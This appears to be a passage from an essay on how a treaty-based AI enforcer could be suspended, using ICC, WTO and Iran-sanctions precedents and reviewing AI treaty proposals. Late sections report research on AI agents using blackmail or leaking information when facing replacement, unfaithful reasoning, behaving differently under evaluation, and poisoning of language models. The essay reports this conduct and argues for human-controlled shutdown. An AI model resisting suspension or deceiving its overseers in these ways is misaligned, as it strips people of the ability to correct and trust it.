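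The exemption ended because it expired unless the Council renewed it. If it had instead lasted until the Council voted to end it, the United States could have vetoed that vote, and the exemption might still be in force. American soldiers still had some protection after it expired. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the United States dropped the resolution partly because it had already secured bilateral protection from nearly 90 states. Like the governments that negotiated export restraints, it had found another way to get much of what it wanted.

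### Kenya's request

In 2013, African governments asked the UN Security Council to defer the cases against Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy, William Ruto. The ICC had charged both men over the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. The governments argued that Kenya needed its leaders at home because gunmen had just attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi and Kenyan troops were fighting in Somalia.

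On 15 November seven Council members voted for a deferral, none voted against and eight abstained, which left the request two votes short. The United Nations' *Security Council Resolution Seeking Deferral of Kenyan Leaders' Trial Fails* (2013) records the abstainers' reasons. Britain said the question was whether the proceedings themselves threatened peace, and that they did not. South Korea did not want to set a precedent for the Council obstructing the Court. Others thought milder solutions were available, since the Court had already postponed Kenyatta's trial and its member states were about to discuss letting defendants take part by video.

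Rwanda replied that Western powers used Article 16 to "protect their own". The complaint has some merit, because the Council had twice shielded peacekeepers under pressure from a permanent member, though nobody had accused them of anything, and it now applied a strict test to a state with no veto. The African Union had threatened to ask the 34 of its members that belonged to the Court to leave it, according to Nation's *Uhuru Kenyatta's bid to stop ICC trials fails at the UN*. No mass departure followed, and both cases later collapsed for lack of evidence.

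The Council appears never to have used Article 16 to stop an active case, so it is hard to judge how well a pause would work. The article has been fairly resistant to abuse, but this is partly because it is so difficult to use.

### Peace talks and American sanctions

The war in Ukraine has revived interest in Article 16. The ICC issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in March 2023, and an American draft peace plan in November 2025 raised the question of what would happen to that warrant. According to Euronews (2025), the Court's deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told reporters that the Council could ask for a deferral to help a peace agreement, but that this would be only a "temporary stop".

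A state that was considering hosting talks with Putin then asked the Court what to do about its duty to arrest him. *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?* (Maia, 2026) analyses the judges' answer of 9 June 2026. They held that Article 16 is the only way to suspend a case, and that a state which foresees a difficulty must consult the Court and may not set the warrant aside itself. But if a host did not arrest a visiting leader at a peace conference formally convened by the UN, the judges could consider the host's duties under the UN Charter when deciding whether it had broken the Rome Statute. This is almost the opposite of a self-judging clause, because the state must leave the decision to others even when it could affect whether a war ends.

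The United States has meanwhile put pressure on the Court by other means. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States meant to dismantle the Court "brick by brick". Venezuela and Chad announced their withdrawal about two weeks later, according to Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026). In October the United States imposed financial sanctions on the Court as an institution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Role of the International Criminal Court (ICC)* (2026).

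Member states have a six-month grace period before the sanctions take effect. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) reports that, in return, the United States wants the Court to lose its power over citizens of non-member states, wherever they commit their crimes. Amnesty International's secretary general says the United States also demands immunity for heads of state and an end to the investigation in Palestine.

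Article 16 could not provide any of this permanently, and France or Britain could block even a one-year pause. I doubt a clause that was easier to invoke would have done much to keep the United States from attacking the Court itself, since the United States was already asking for permanent immunity in 2002.

### How the Appellate Body stopped working

The WTO's rules contain no procedure for suspending the Appellate Body. The body has seven seats with four-year terms, and three members hear each appeal. The rules require governments to fill vacancies as they arise, but they also require consensus on every appointment, so any government can block one.

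The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of certain members of the WTO Appellate Body who had ruled against the United States. The first Trump administration then refused all appointments, and as the remaining members' terms expired, the body shrank to one member by 11 December 2019. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration wanted to reconsider the future of appeals as part of wider reform talks.

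WTO members are still bound by all their obligations to each other, and panels still hear complaints. A panel's ruling normally takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But if the loser appeals, the ruling can't take effect until the appeal is over. Since there is nobody to hear the appeal, the loser can block the ruling indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and it gives every losing government a veto that the WTO's founders had abolished.

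The United States uses this veto too. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time and also appealed a ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. But some governments use panel rulings as a basis for negotiation. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles because they are trying to settle the dispute.

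Other members have built a partial substitute. WTO rules allow two governments to send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020, the participants agree in advance to use this procedure for appeals among themselves. They include the EU, China, Canada, Australia and Brazil. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* observes that the arbitrators have already revisited the old case law on how much deference a panel owes to national anti-dumping authorities, and suggests that they might do the same for safeguards. The arrangement does not help governments with complaints against the United States, which has not joined.

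On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019 of the Appellate Body departing from WTO agreements. It also rejected the idea that the body should operate while members discussed reform. Colombia replied that reform talks were no reason to keep the body closed.

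This disagreement is about what happens by default until the talks produce an agreement. The talks have no deadline, and the United States has what it wants for as long as they last, so it has no reason to hurry even if it sincerely wants reform.

### Did rigid rules cause the shutdown?

Goldstein and Sykes (2025), in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity*, argue that the WTO was itself responsible for much of this. Under GATT, a losing government could block a ruling. Members nevertheless adopted 89 of 120 reports, about three-quarters, and authorised retaliation only once. Governments followed most rules because they valued continued cooperation, and they tolerated some unresolved disputes and unofficial arrangements such as export restraints.

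The WTO replaced this with a treaty about seven times as long and rulings that the loser could not block. But governments still needed consensus to change the rules, so a member that found the Appellate Body's reading of a rule intolerable had almost no chance of getting the rule rewritten. The Appellate Body also expected panels to follow its earlier decisions, so an unwelcome reading applied to later cases too.

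Goldstein and Sykes think that several of these readings were wrong and removed flexibility the United States had bargained for. These include the strict safeguard rulings and the rulings against "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties. Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 for a product at home and sells one unit in the United States for $90 and another for $110. Its average American price equals its home price, but an authority that uses zeroing counts the second sale as a difference of zero instead of minus $10, and so finds an average dumping margin of $5. American negotiators had made sure that the text did not ban zeroing, but the Appellate Body prohibited it anyway.

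A third ruling, from 2011, made it harder to impose duties on subsidised Chinese goods. The United States had treated cheap inputs and loans from Chinese state-owned firms as government subsidies. The Appellate Body ruled that they counted as such only if the firms also performed a governmental function. In Goldstein and Sykes's view, this weakened one of the few tools available against Chinese industrial policy.

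Goldstein and Sykes's account explains the bipartisan hostility to the Appellate Body better than one that blames Donald Trump alone, because Obama's officials began blocking reappointments and Biden's kept the body closed. But domestic politics still matters, since Obama's officials objected to particular members and let the body continue, whereas Trump's stopped it altogether. The most important safeguard rulings were more than a decade old by then, so they cannot explain the timing. The rulings on the security exception, which Goldstein and Sykes include among the grievances, cannot explain it either, because the first came in 2019, when the block was already well under way. Those rulings may, however, have encouraged Biden's officials to continue the block.

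China's rise is another possible cause. Goldstein and Sykes include it in their argument, because the WTO could not write new rules for a state-directed economy without China's consent. China's rise probably did more than any single ruling to turn American voters against the trading system, since the job losses fell heavily on manufacturing areas in swing states. But other countries also lost jobs to Chinese competition, and most of them want the Appellate Body back. Many American complaints also have little to do with China. One of the zeroing cases was about steel from Mexico, and RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* mentions Brazil's successful challenge to American cotton subsidies.

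The harder problem for Goldstein and Sykes is that only the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, although the same rules applied to everyone. Argentina, India and the EU all lost safeguard cases too, and any of them could have done the same. Strict rulings seem to have been one reason for closing the body, but a government also had to believe that it could manage without one. That is easier for the largest economy because it can threaten tariffs by itself, which smaller economies usually cannot do.

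There is also some doubt about whether GATT's flexibility would have satisfied the United States. Goldstein and Sykes acknowledge that frustration with unresolved GATT disputes led Washington to impose sanctions on its own authority. American departures from the rules on tariffs, subsidies and equal treatment have also grown since the Appellate Body closed, more than one would expect from a government that only wanted easier safeguards and its old method of calculating duties.

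Rigidity was probably a cause, though not a sufficient one. I find the argument most persuasive where it shows that one consensus rule made the Appellate Body nearly impossible to correct while another made it very easy to close. An AI enforcer could have the same weakness if changing how it interprets the agreement required unanimity. It would also need software updates, replacement parts and renewed access keys. If each of these required every party's approval, any party could shut the enforcer down by withholding approval, without invoking a suspension clause.

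### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The Security Council endorsed the deal, known as the JCPOA, in Resolution 2231, which provided for lifting UN sanctions on Iran. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke its promises, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

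The solution was to reverse the vote, a procedure that diplomats call snapback. It works in three steps:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so Britain, for instance, could restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen Council members disagreed. The trigger was close to self-judging, since it depended on what the notifying state believed. The power was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the resolution that created it.

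The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most Council members said it was no longer a participant, and the attempt had no practical effect at the UN. Britain, France and Germany gave notice to start snapback on 28 August 2025. They could not have waited much longer, because a notice after 18 September would have left fewer than 30 days before the resolution expired.

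On 19 September the Council voted on a South Korean draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, five short of the nine votes needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*). Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution for six months to allow more diplomacy. Western members objected because the draft required no concessions from Iran in exchange (Security Council Report, 2025). The draft failed on 26 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, and the sanctions returned the following evening.

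Nobody needed to use a veto. Under the ordinary procedure, the Council has to vote to impose sanctions, so Russia and China could have blocked them. The reversed default prevented that, as its designers intended.

### The dispute over validity

Russia and China say the sanctions never lawfully returned. They argue that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by failing to meet their own commitments and reimposing national sanctions. They also argue, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), that the Europeans bypassed a dispute procedure that gives the parties 35 days to resolve a disagreement first. In a statement published by Iran Watch, Russia concludes that the snapback notification was "null and void" and binds no other state.

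The Europeans had formally opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, so the claim that they skipped it is weak unless they had to start again. The argument about their own conduct is more serious, because a state that has stopped keeping its side of a bargain has a weaker case for punishing the other side. The United States faced a similar objection in 2020. But Resolution 2231 gives participants the power to restore sanctions and does not say that they must have kept their own commitments. No court has ruled on the question, and each side acts on its own view.

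The disagreement has affected how the sanctions are monitored. The old sanctions included an independent panel of experts to monitor violations and report to the Council. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council has to appoint the experts by consensus and for a year could not agree on any. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Russia told the Council there was no legal basis for the meeting because Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025.

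The sanctions therefore came back by default without the monitoring. The drafters had protected the legal rules from a veto, but not the people who were supposed to check compliance with them. An AI enforcer might likewise restart on schedule with its full powers restored but no data from the states that objected to the restart.

### Who has to act, and who can afford to wait

| Enforcement at issue | What it takes to stop it or keep it stopped | If governments cannot agree | Who gains from delay |
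|---|---|---|---|
| ICC cases | Nine Council votes and no veto, every 12 months | The Court may resume | Opponents of a pause, as its expiry approaches |
| Appellate Body | One government withholding consent | It stays closed | Governments that lose cases |
| UN sanctions on Iran | Nine Council votes and no veto within 30 days of a notice | The sanctions return | The notifying states |
| Monitoring of those sanctions | One Council member withholding consent | The panel stays empty | Iran and anyone evading the sanctions |

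A government that benefits from the default only has to prevent agreement, which is usually much easier than persuading others. The United States lost its peacekeeper exemption in 2004 because of a few weeks' delay, but it has benefited from years of delay at the WTO.

Suppose two states pause an AI enforcer for 30 days, and one of them is secretly exceeding the cap on computing power. If the enforcer stays off until both agree to restart it, the cheating state can prolong the pause by raising one technical objection after another. If it restarts automatically, the cheating state needs the other's consent for every extra day. Automatic restart is safer against cheating when the breakout time is short.

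Automatic resumption is less safe if the enforcer is broken. Article 16 avoids this difficulty because the Security Council pauses the ICC for the sake of peace, and nobody has to repair the Court before it resumes. The American complaint against the Appellate Body was about how the body worked. If it had reopened automatically after a year, its case law would have been the same and the United States would still have objected. An AI enforcer that nobody had repaired would likewise go back to making errors when a 30-day suspension ended, and an honest state would then need the other state's consent to keep it off.

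## What existing AI treaty proposals say about override

Published proposals for AI treaties contain little about when a suspended enforcer should restart or who must agree to it. The review announced in *new ai safety treaty paper out* covers proposals made since 2023. It concentrates on risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement, building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives. Suspension is not among these topics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions withdrawal conditions as something an agreement could include, but leaves enforcement out of its scope.

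Several proposals address related problems, such as how a state leaves a treaty or what happens when rules expire. None of those discussed here gives an AI system full power to judge whether states have complied and to punish those that haven't, though a few come close.

### Proposals that rely on people

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of computing power. States would test emergency response plans and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban.

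The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks), has a more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies, inspectors and whistleblowers would help find hidden chips. Violators would face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

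Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and this ability amounts to an informal override. If monitors mistook ordinary use of an AI model for a forbidden training run, officials could re-examine the evidence before anyone imposed sanctions. But the two members might deadlock if one of them was accused.

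MIRI's researchers also drafted an illustrative treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they are not policymakers. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable, under the treaty agency's supervision. The remaining parties may still act against it later if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

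North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear facilities intact. Under this draft, a state would have to give up its most powerful chips before leaving, and with them most of what it might want to use. Such a large loss makes the clause hard to abuse, but also unattractive to a state with an honest complaint. A state that distrusted the enforcement system might keep its chips and stop cooperating instead.

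Finke recommends only four months' notice, mainly because he wants to protect the parties from a country that never joined, whereas the MIRI draft protects them from a party that leaves. In his scenario, an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest project of this kind took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume its own development in time to stay ahead. Four months is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. If no capable outsider existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

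The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke assumes that no party can halt another's AI development, so there would be no enforcer to suspend, and a violator would mainly risk its reputation.

### Rules built into chips and contracts

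Other proposals take the decision away from officials. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an inspector trusted by all the major powers would be hard to find. It proposes adding a tamper-resistant mechanism to AI chips so that the hardware serves as the trusted third party.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two ways to use chips with these guarantees. The chips could report the computations they have run and leave states to respond, or they could block forbidden computations, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks. In the basic design, no state could drop the rules alone, because the chips accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of every approving state.

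Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months. If the approving states had not agreed on a replacement, the chips would lock down or revert to a more restrictive baseline. Failure to agree would thus stop the activity that the rules restrict, whereas at the WTO it keeps the Appellate Body closed. A state could refuse to sign to extract concessions from the others. This would be most dangerous if the state had secretly freed its own chips from the controls, because its refusal would then disable only the other states' chips.

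To prevent a lockdown, a majority of the approving states, or even one of them, could be allowed to extend the existing rules. But a state might then accept stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. Always allowing small computations would make a lockdown less harmful, although this would be very difficult to build into early versions.

None of this helps much if the rules are faulty. Every approving state must sign a correction, and waiting for the rules to expire only leads to a lockdown. The paper concludes that an agreement in which chips only report would probably be more stable. If one side cheated, the other could abandon the limits at once, whereas built-in rules would hold the honest side back while the cheat extended its lead. The same reasoning supports a quick way to suspend an AI enforcer, because a party may need it most when its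 rival has already escaped the limits.

These chips would apply fixed rules rather than judge individual cases. According to the paper, a program probably could not tell from technical data alone whether a given computation is dangerous, since the harm often depends on what people do with the result. An AI enforcer might be able to make such judgments, but mistakes in them would also be the hardest to prove.

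Automated contracts have similar limits. *Smart treaties* explains that a blockchain program can pay out only money that states have already deposited, and that a faulty sensor could trigger a mistaken payment. The arbitrator who reports violations would need a private key, a secret number that works like a password but cannot be reset. If the arbitrator lost it, enforcement would end without anyone deciding to end it.

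The same paper describes how the Ethereum community overrode a contract on its blockchain. In June 2016 a thief exploited a programming error to take cryptocurrency worth $50 million from the contract, and the community rolled back the transaction history to undo the theft. Like the letters to the Bank of England, this was an improvised exception. It was probably the right result for the victims, but it meant that the people who maintained the system could overrule a contract that was supposed to execute itself.

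*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter check, in which an AI agent must supply a computer-verifiable proof that an action respects the agreed limits before the action can run. The framework is for agents that buy services or exchange information for their users, not for treaties. The proof also covers only the cases its underlying model allows, so an action could pass the check and still do harm if the model leaves out something important.

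### AI agents that follow a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, an AI system does interpret the agreement. States would deploy AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them, consult the rulings of any tribunal the treaty had set up, and estimate the likelihood of a breach. It would refuse if that likelihood exceeded the legal risk the parties had accepted. An official who wanted to start a training run above the cap would therefore need a way to do it without such an agent.

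*Demonstrating Restraint* similarly proposes that developers write respect for national sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. However, training does not always produce the intended behaviour.

Agents of this kind restrain the state that uses them and do not judge or punish other states. *Treaty-Following AI* briefly suggests that a treaty could require each party to deploy separate agents to police private AI systems on its territory. It also suggests auditing agents' legal judgments against those of a certified AI agent. Both would be closer to an AI enforcer, but neither would punish a government.

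The article leaves open when a treaty should allow withdrawal, derogation or reservations (declarations that a state does not accept part of the treaty). According to the article, agents could handle different obligations for different states if each state's agents were told which version applied. Deciding who tells them is harder. If a government could inform its own agents that an obligation was suspended, the clause would be self-judging in practice, even if the treaty provided otherwise. If the message had to come from a joint body, the agents might keep refusing orders in a real emergency while that body deliberated.

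The article also says that states should keep the power to pause their agents at a moment's notice, and it uses this power to argue that a state is legally responsible for what its agents do. Pausing an agent that only refuses orders is fairly harmless, because its work stops along with its refusals. The danger is that the government replaces it with an agent that obeys every order. One of the article's main unsolved problems is how other states could check for such a replacement.

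### The nearest thing to an AI enforcer

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä imagines a future where many powerful AI systems bargain with one another but cannot tell whether the others intend to keep their promises. They might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power to check their intentions. Building it together would make it hard for any one of them to bias it secretly.

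Leskelä mentions that a central system could also punish parties that break their promises, but focuses on one that only verifies. The parties are AI systems, not states, and Leskelä does not discuss how they would suspend the arbitrator. Leskelä warns, however, that simple automatic commitments lack flexibility and "corrigibility", or openness to correction, when something unexpected happens. The example is nuclear deterrence, where unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches.

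| Proposal | What enforces the agreement | What it provides for pausing or leaving | Is it an AI enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Officials, inspectors and sanctions | A small council can change the rules | No |
| Finke | Mainly the threat to a violator's reputation | Withdrawal on four months' notice | No |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Chips that refuse forbidden computations | Rules expire; changing them takes every approving state | No, because the chips apply fixed rules |
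| *Smart treaties* | A program that pays out deposits | No agreed way to pause | No, because a trusted third party must report violations |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | Each state's own AI agents | Derogation and withdrawal left open | Partly, because the agents judge only their own actions |
| Leskelä | A central AI arbitrator | Not discussed | Nearly, but it mainly verifies, and for AI systems |

### Speed and shared faults

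An AI enforcer could detect a suspected violation and shut down a data centre within seconds. Earlier enforcement was slow enough to give governments time to object. An exporting country had to give thirty days' notice before retaliating against a safeguard, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned only after thirty days. The notice periods in the AI proposals are meant to protect the parties from a sudden change in who is bound or who is ahead, and would not help a state whose chips the enforcer had just wrongly shut down.

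Speed is also a main reason to want an AI enforcer. If states can verify compliance almost in real time, a state that cheats has to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considered implausible in 2025. Slowing the enforcer down to allow objections would give up some of that protection.

If copies of one AI model monitor every data centre, a single flaw may affect all the parties at once. Human inspectors also make mistakes, but they usually don't all make the same one at the same time. Most escape clauses deal with trouble in one country while the others carry on. A shared fault would be more like the pandemic, when the EU suspended its budget limits for every member. But the fault might not hurt every party equally. An enforcer that misread one type of chip would mainly harm the state that used that chip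 most, and that state's rival might have little reason to fix the problem quickly.

Someone might also cause a shared fault deliberately. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies of a network of websites and social media accounts that produced as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false stories at least 33 percent of the time. A state could similarly publish false records of how governments apply a treaty. Agents that relied only on authenticated records would be less vulnerable.

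Another defence is to use systems built by different countries. The chip proposal discusses a design in which two rival blocs each supply a security processor, and the device locks down if the two disagree. Two separately developed AI enforcers could check each other in the same way. They would be less likely to share a flaw, but each disagreement would interrupt enforcement, and a bloc could try to cause an interruption deliberately.

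### Telling a fault from an unwelcome ruling

Engineers can show that a meter is broken by testing it against a working one. It is much harder to show that a judgment was faulty, because the losing state always has a reason to call it faulty. No comparable test could have settled the American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body.

An AI enforcer's written reasons may not be its real ones. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that follow from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit organisations, instead of using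 the method and relying on evidence from states.

The article cites other research showing that models sometimes misstate the reasons for their decisions, and that penalising openly stated misbehaviour in training taught them to leave it out of their written reasoning. The article warns that a very skilled legal reasoner could justify a bad conclusion so well that nobody would detect the flaw.

Poor legal ability is a less serious worry. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading international moot court. The arguments received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although the judges found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have improved greatly since then, but greater skill does not make their stated reasons more honest. Some of the cited research found that reasoning became less faithful on many tasks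 as models grew larger and more capable.

One reply is that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. People trust judges who decide similar cases consistently and resist improper influence. States could test an AI enforcer in the same way, and more thoroughly, by giving it thousands of invented cases before relying on it. They could also rerun a disputed case with the two states' names swapped. A different result would be fairly good evidence of bias. This seems more promising than trying to work out exactly how the system reasons.

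*Treaty-Following AI* cites evidence that models may change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, so an enforcer could pass such tests and still fail in use. This matters most after a suspension, when the parties have to decide whether a repair has worked. Passing a test would be weak evidence of that unless the test closely resembled real operation, and the state that had wanted the suspension could fairly object.

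A tribunal of human experts could give a final answer on what the treaty means. The article suggests that the tribunal rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that the parties could compare the enforcer's decisions with its rulings. Those rulings would not cover every case, and a losing state could accuse the tribunal of bias too. Still, an enforcer's decision that contradicted an earlier tribunal ruling would be much easier to call a fault than one that a government merely disliked.

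### Whether the enforcer would cooperate

When the Security Council paused possible International Criminal Court cases against peacekeepers in 2002, nobody had to worry that the court's staff would hide files or continue the cases in secret. A suspended AI enforcer would have to stop using its powers, leave its records intact and not act through any other system it could reach. Its developers could train it to do this, but the evidence on current training methods is not reassuring.

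*Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which a range of leading AI agents faced replacement by a newer version or a change in their company's goals. Some used blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct commands not to. The situations were artificial, so the tests do not show how often agents would do this in practice. But suspension would put an enforcer in a similar position, since it too might face replacement or new instructions.

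A well-designed enforcer might also have good reason to hesitate before accepting a suspension, because a state that is about to be caught cheating may request one. But if the enforcer decided which requests were genuine, it would be judging its own case. Someone else therefore has to decide, and the enforcer has to accept that decision even when its evidence suggests that the request is dishonest.

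The safest way to suspend an AI enforcer would not depend on its consent. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that governments mostly control human agents through the threat of later punishment, whereas an AI system depends from moment to moment on computers that somebody can turn off. This is an advantage over a human enforcer, but it applies most easily to an agent that runs on its own government's machines. If a shared enforcer ran in one state's data centres, that state could stop it at any time, regardless of the treaty. If it ran in several countries so that no government could stop it alone, they would have to act together to turn it off, possibly while it was wrongly shutting down one state's chips to another's benefit.

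## What the treaty records have in common and where they differ

States have never had to suspend an AI enforcer, so the evidence on how a suspension clause might work comes from older treaty regimes. Governments answered the six questions about a clause very differently from one regime to another.

| Regime | Trigger | Who judges it | Price | Protected core | Time limit | Return to normal | Main way it failed |
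|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import safeguards, as reformed in 1995 | Rising imports that seriously injure an industry | The importing government, subject to WTO rulings | Compensation or retaliation, in many cases only after three years | Other products; equal treatment of suppliers | Four years, extendable to eight, or ten for a developing country | Gradual loosening, then a waiting period | Governments used other trade barriers instead |
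| GATT security exception | War or another international emergency | The government, though panels have reviewed claims since 2019 | None | None | None | No set procedure | The United States used it for broad steel tariffs |
| Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The departing state | None | None | None; exit is permanent after three months' notice | No provision | North Korea gave notice when inspectors asked to see more |
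| Human-rights derogations | An emergency that threatens the life of the nation | The government, then an international court or committee | None | Certain rights, such as freedom from torture | None fixed | Rights apply in full once the measures end | Some emergencies lasted for years, and autocracies violated the core |
| Gold standard | War | The government | None fixed | The promise to restore the old gold price | The war and an adjustment period | Return at the old price | Governments postponed the return or never made it |
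| Bretton Woods exchange rates | An undefined "fundamental disequilibrium" | The government, with IMF approval for large changes | Possible loss of IMF loans | Duty to hold the new rate | None; the change is permanent | None | Governments waited until speculators forced them to act |
| Exchange Rate Mechanism | None fixed | All participants together | None | Duty to hold the new rate | None; the change is permanent | None | Investors sold currencies in advance |
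| EU budget limits | A severe downturn, or exceptional circumstances outside a state's control | National ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | None | Sustainable public finances | One year at a time; four years for defence | Limits apply again when the period ends | Ministers prolonged one clause and widened the other |
| International Criminal Court | A threat to peace | The UN Security Council | None | The Court's other cases | 12 months, renewable | Automatic unless the Council renews the pause | The Council shielded peacekeepers whom nobody had accused |
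| WTO Appellate Body | No clause | Any member can block appointments | None | All trade obligations | None | Needs every member's consent | One member has kept it closed since 2019 |
| UN sanctions on Iran | The 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted them | Any participant could end the suspension | None | Iran's nuclear limits | October 2025 | Automatic 30 days after a notice, unless the Council votes otherwise | The sanctions returned without independent monitors |

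### A price is rare, and checks only partly replace it

Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on a penalty to keep governments from using escape clauses over minor problems. Only two of these eleven regimes set one. Compensation for trade safeguards became rare after the 1960s, and the IMF could withhold loans only from a member that changed its exchange rate despite the IMF's objection.

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, draws on Pelc's work to suggest that compensation and proof of an emergency are alternative ways of preventing abuse. This idea fits safeguards after 1995, European derogations and the EU's budget clauses fairly well, because each has someone other than the party invoking the clause examine the claim. It does not fit the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the security exception before 2019, neither of which required compensation or had a working check on the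 claim.

Human-rights treaties may not require a state that uses an escape clause to compensate other states because those states don't need it. A tariff harms particular exporters, but other governments lose little when a state restricts its own citizens' meetings. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, illustrate the difference with child labour and missiles. A state that bans work by anyone under 18 would still rather have an agreement in which its partner bans it only for those under 15 than no agreement. A superpower that cuts its missiles further than its rival does would rather have had no agreement. A cap on AI computing power resembles the missile case, in which one state's departure from the agreement does other states great harm that no payment is likely to make up for.

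Checks also require somebody willing to bring a case. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note some evidence that the drafters of derogation clauses expected states to challenge one another, but states have rarely done so, and only in Europe, so most challenges come from individuals. Reviewers also need to know what governments are doing. Koremenos and Hong find serious uncertainty about other parties' behaviour in 2 percent of economic agreements, compared with 43 percent of security agreements and 46 percent of human-rights agreements. Checking is therefore easiest in economic agreements, where a price is also easiest to set.

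The treaty records give good support to the claim that fewer escape clauses than theory suggests require a state to give something up to use them. Verification takes the place of that requirement mainly where a court or joint body already existed to carry it out.

### Strict review drives some states away, but most stay

The safeguard rulings and the closure of the Appellate Body are the best-known evidence that strict review backfires. Helfer adds two examples from outside trade. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human-rights treaties and from the jurisdiction of international review bodies whose interpretations had in effect abolished the death penalty there. Several Latin American countries later left investment treaties, complaining that arbitrators favoured investors. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) likewise treats withdrawal as one way states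 respond to unfavourable rulings.

However, governments preferred anti-dumping duties to safeguards long before the Appellate Body existed. Britain and Türkiye both lost important derogation cases and stayed in the European Convention. States also rarely withdraw from treaties in general. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, but these involved only 191 of 5,416 treaties, or 3.5 percent.

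Some states also left as a bargaining move, to influence an institution they still wanted to belong to. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. The Soviet Union and its allies had left the same two bodies and the World Health Organization in the 1950s, and they also came back.

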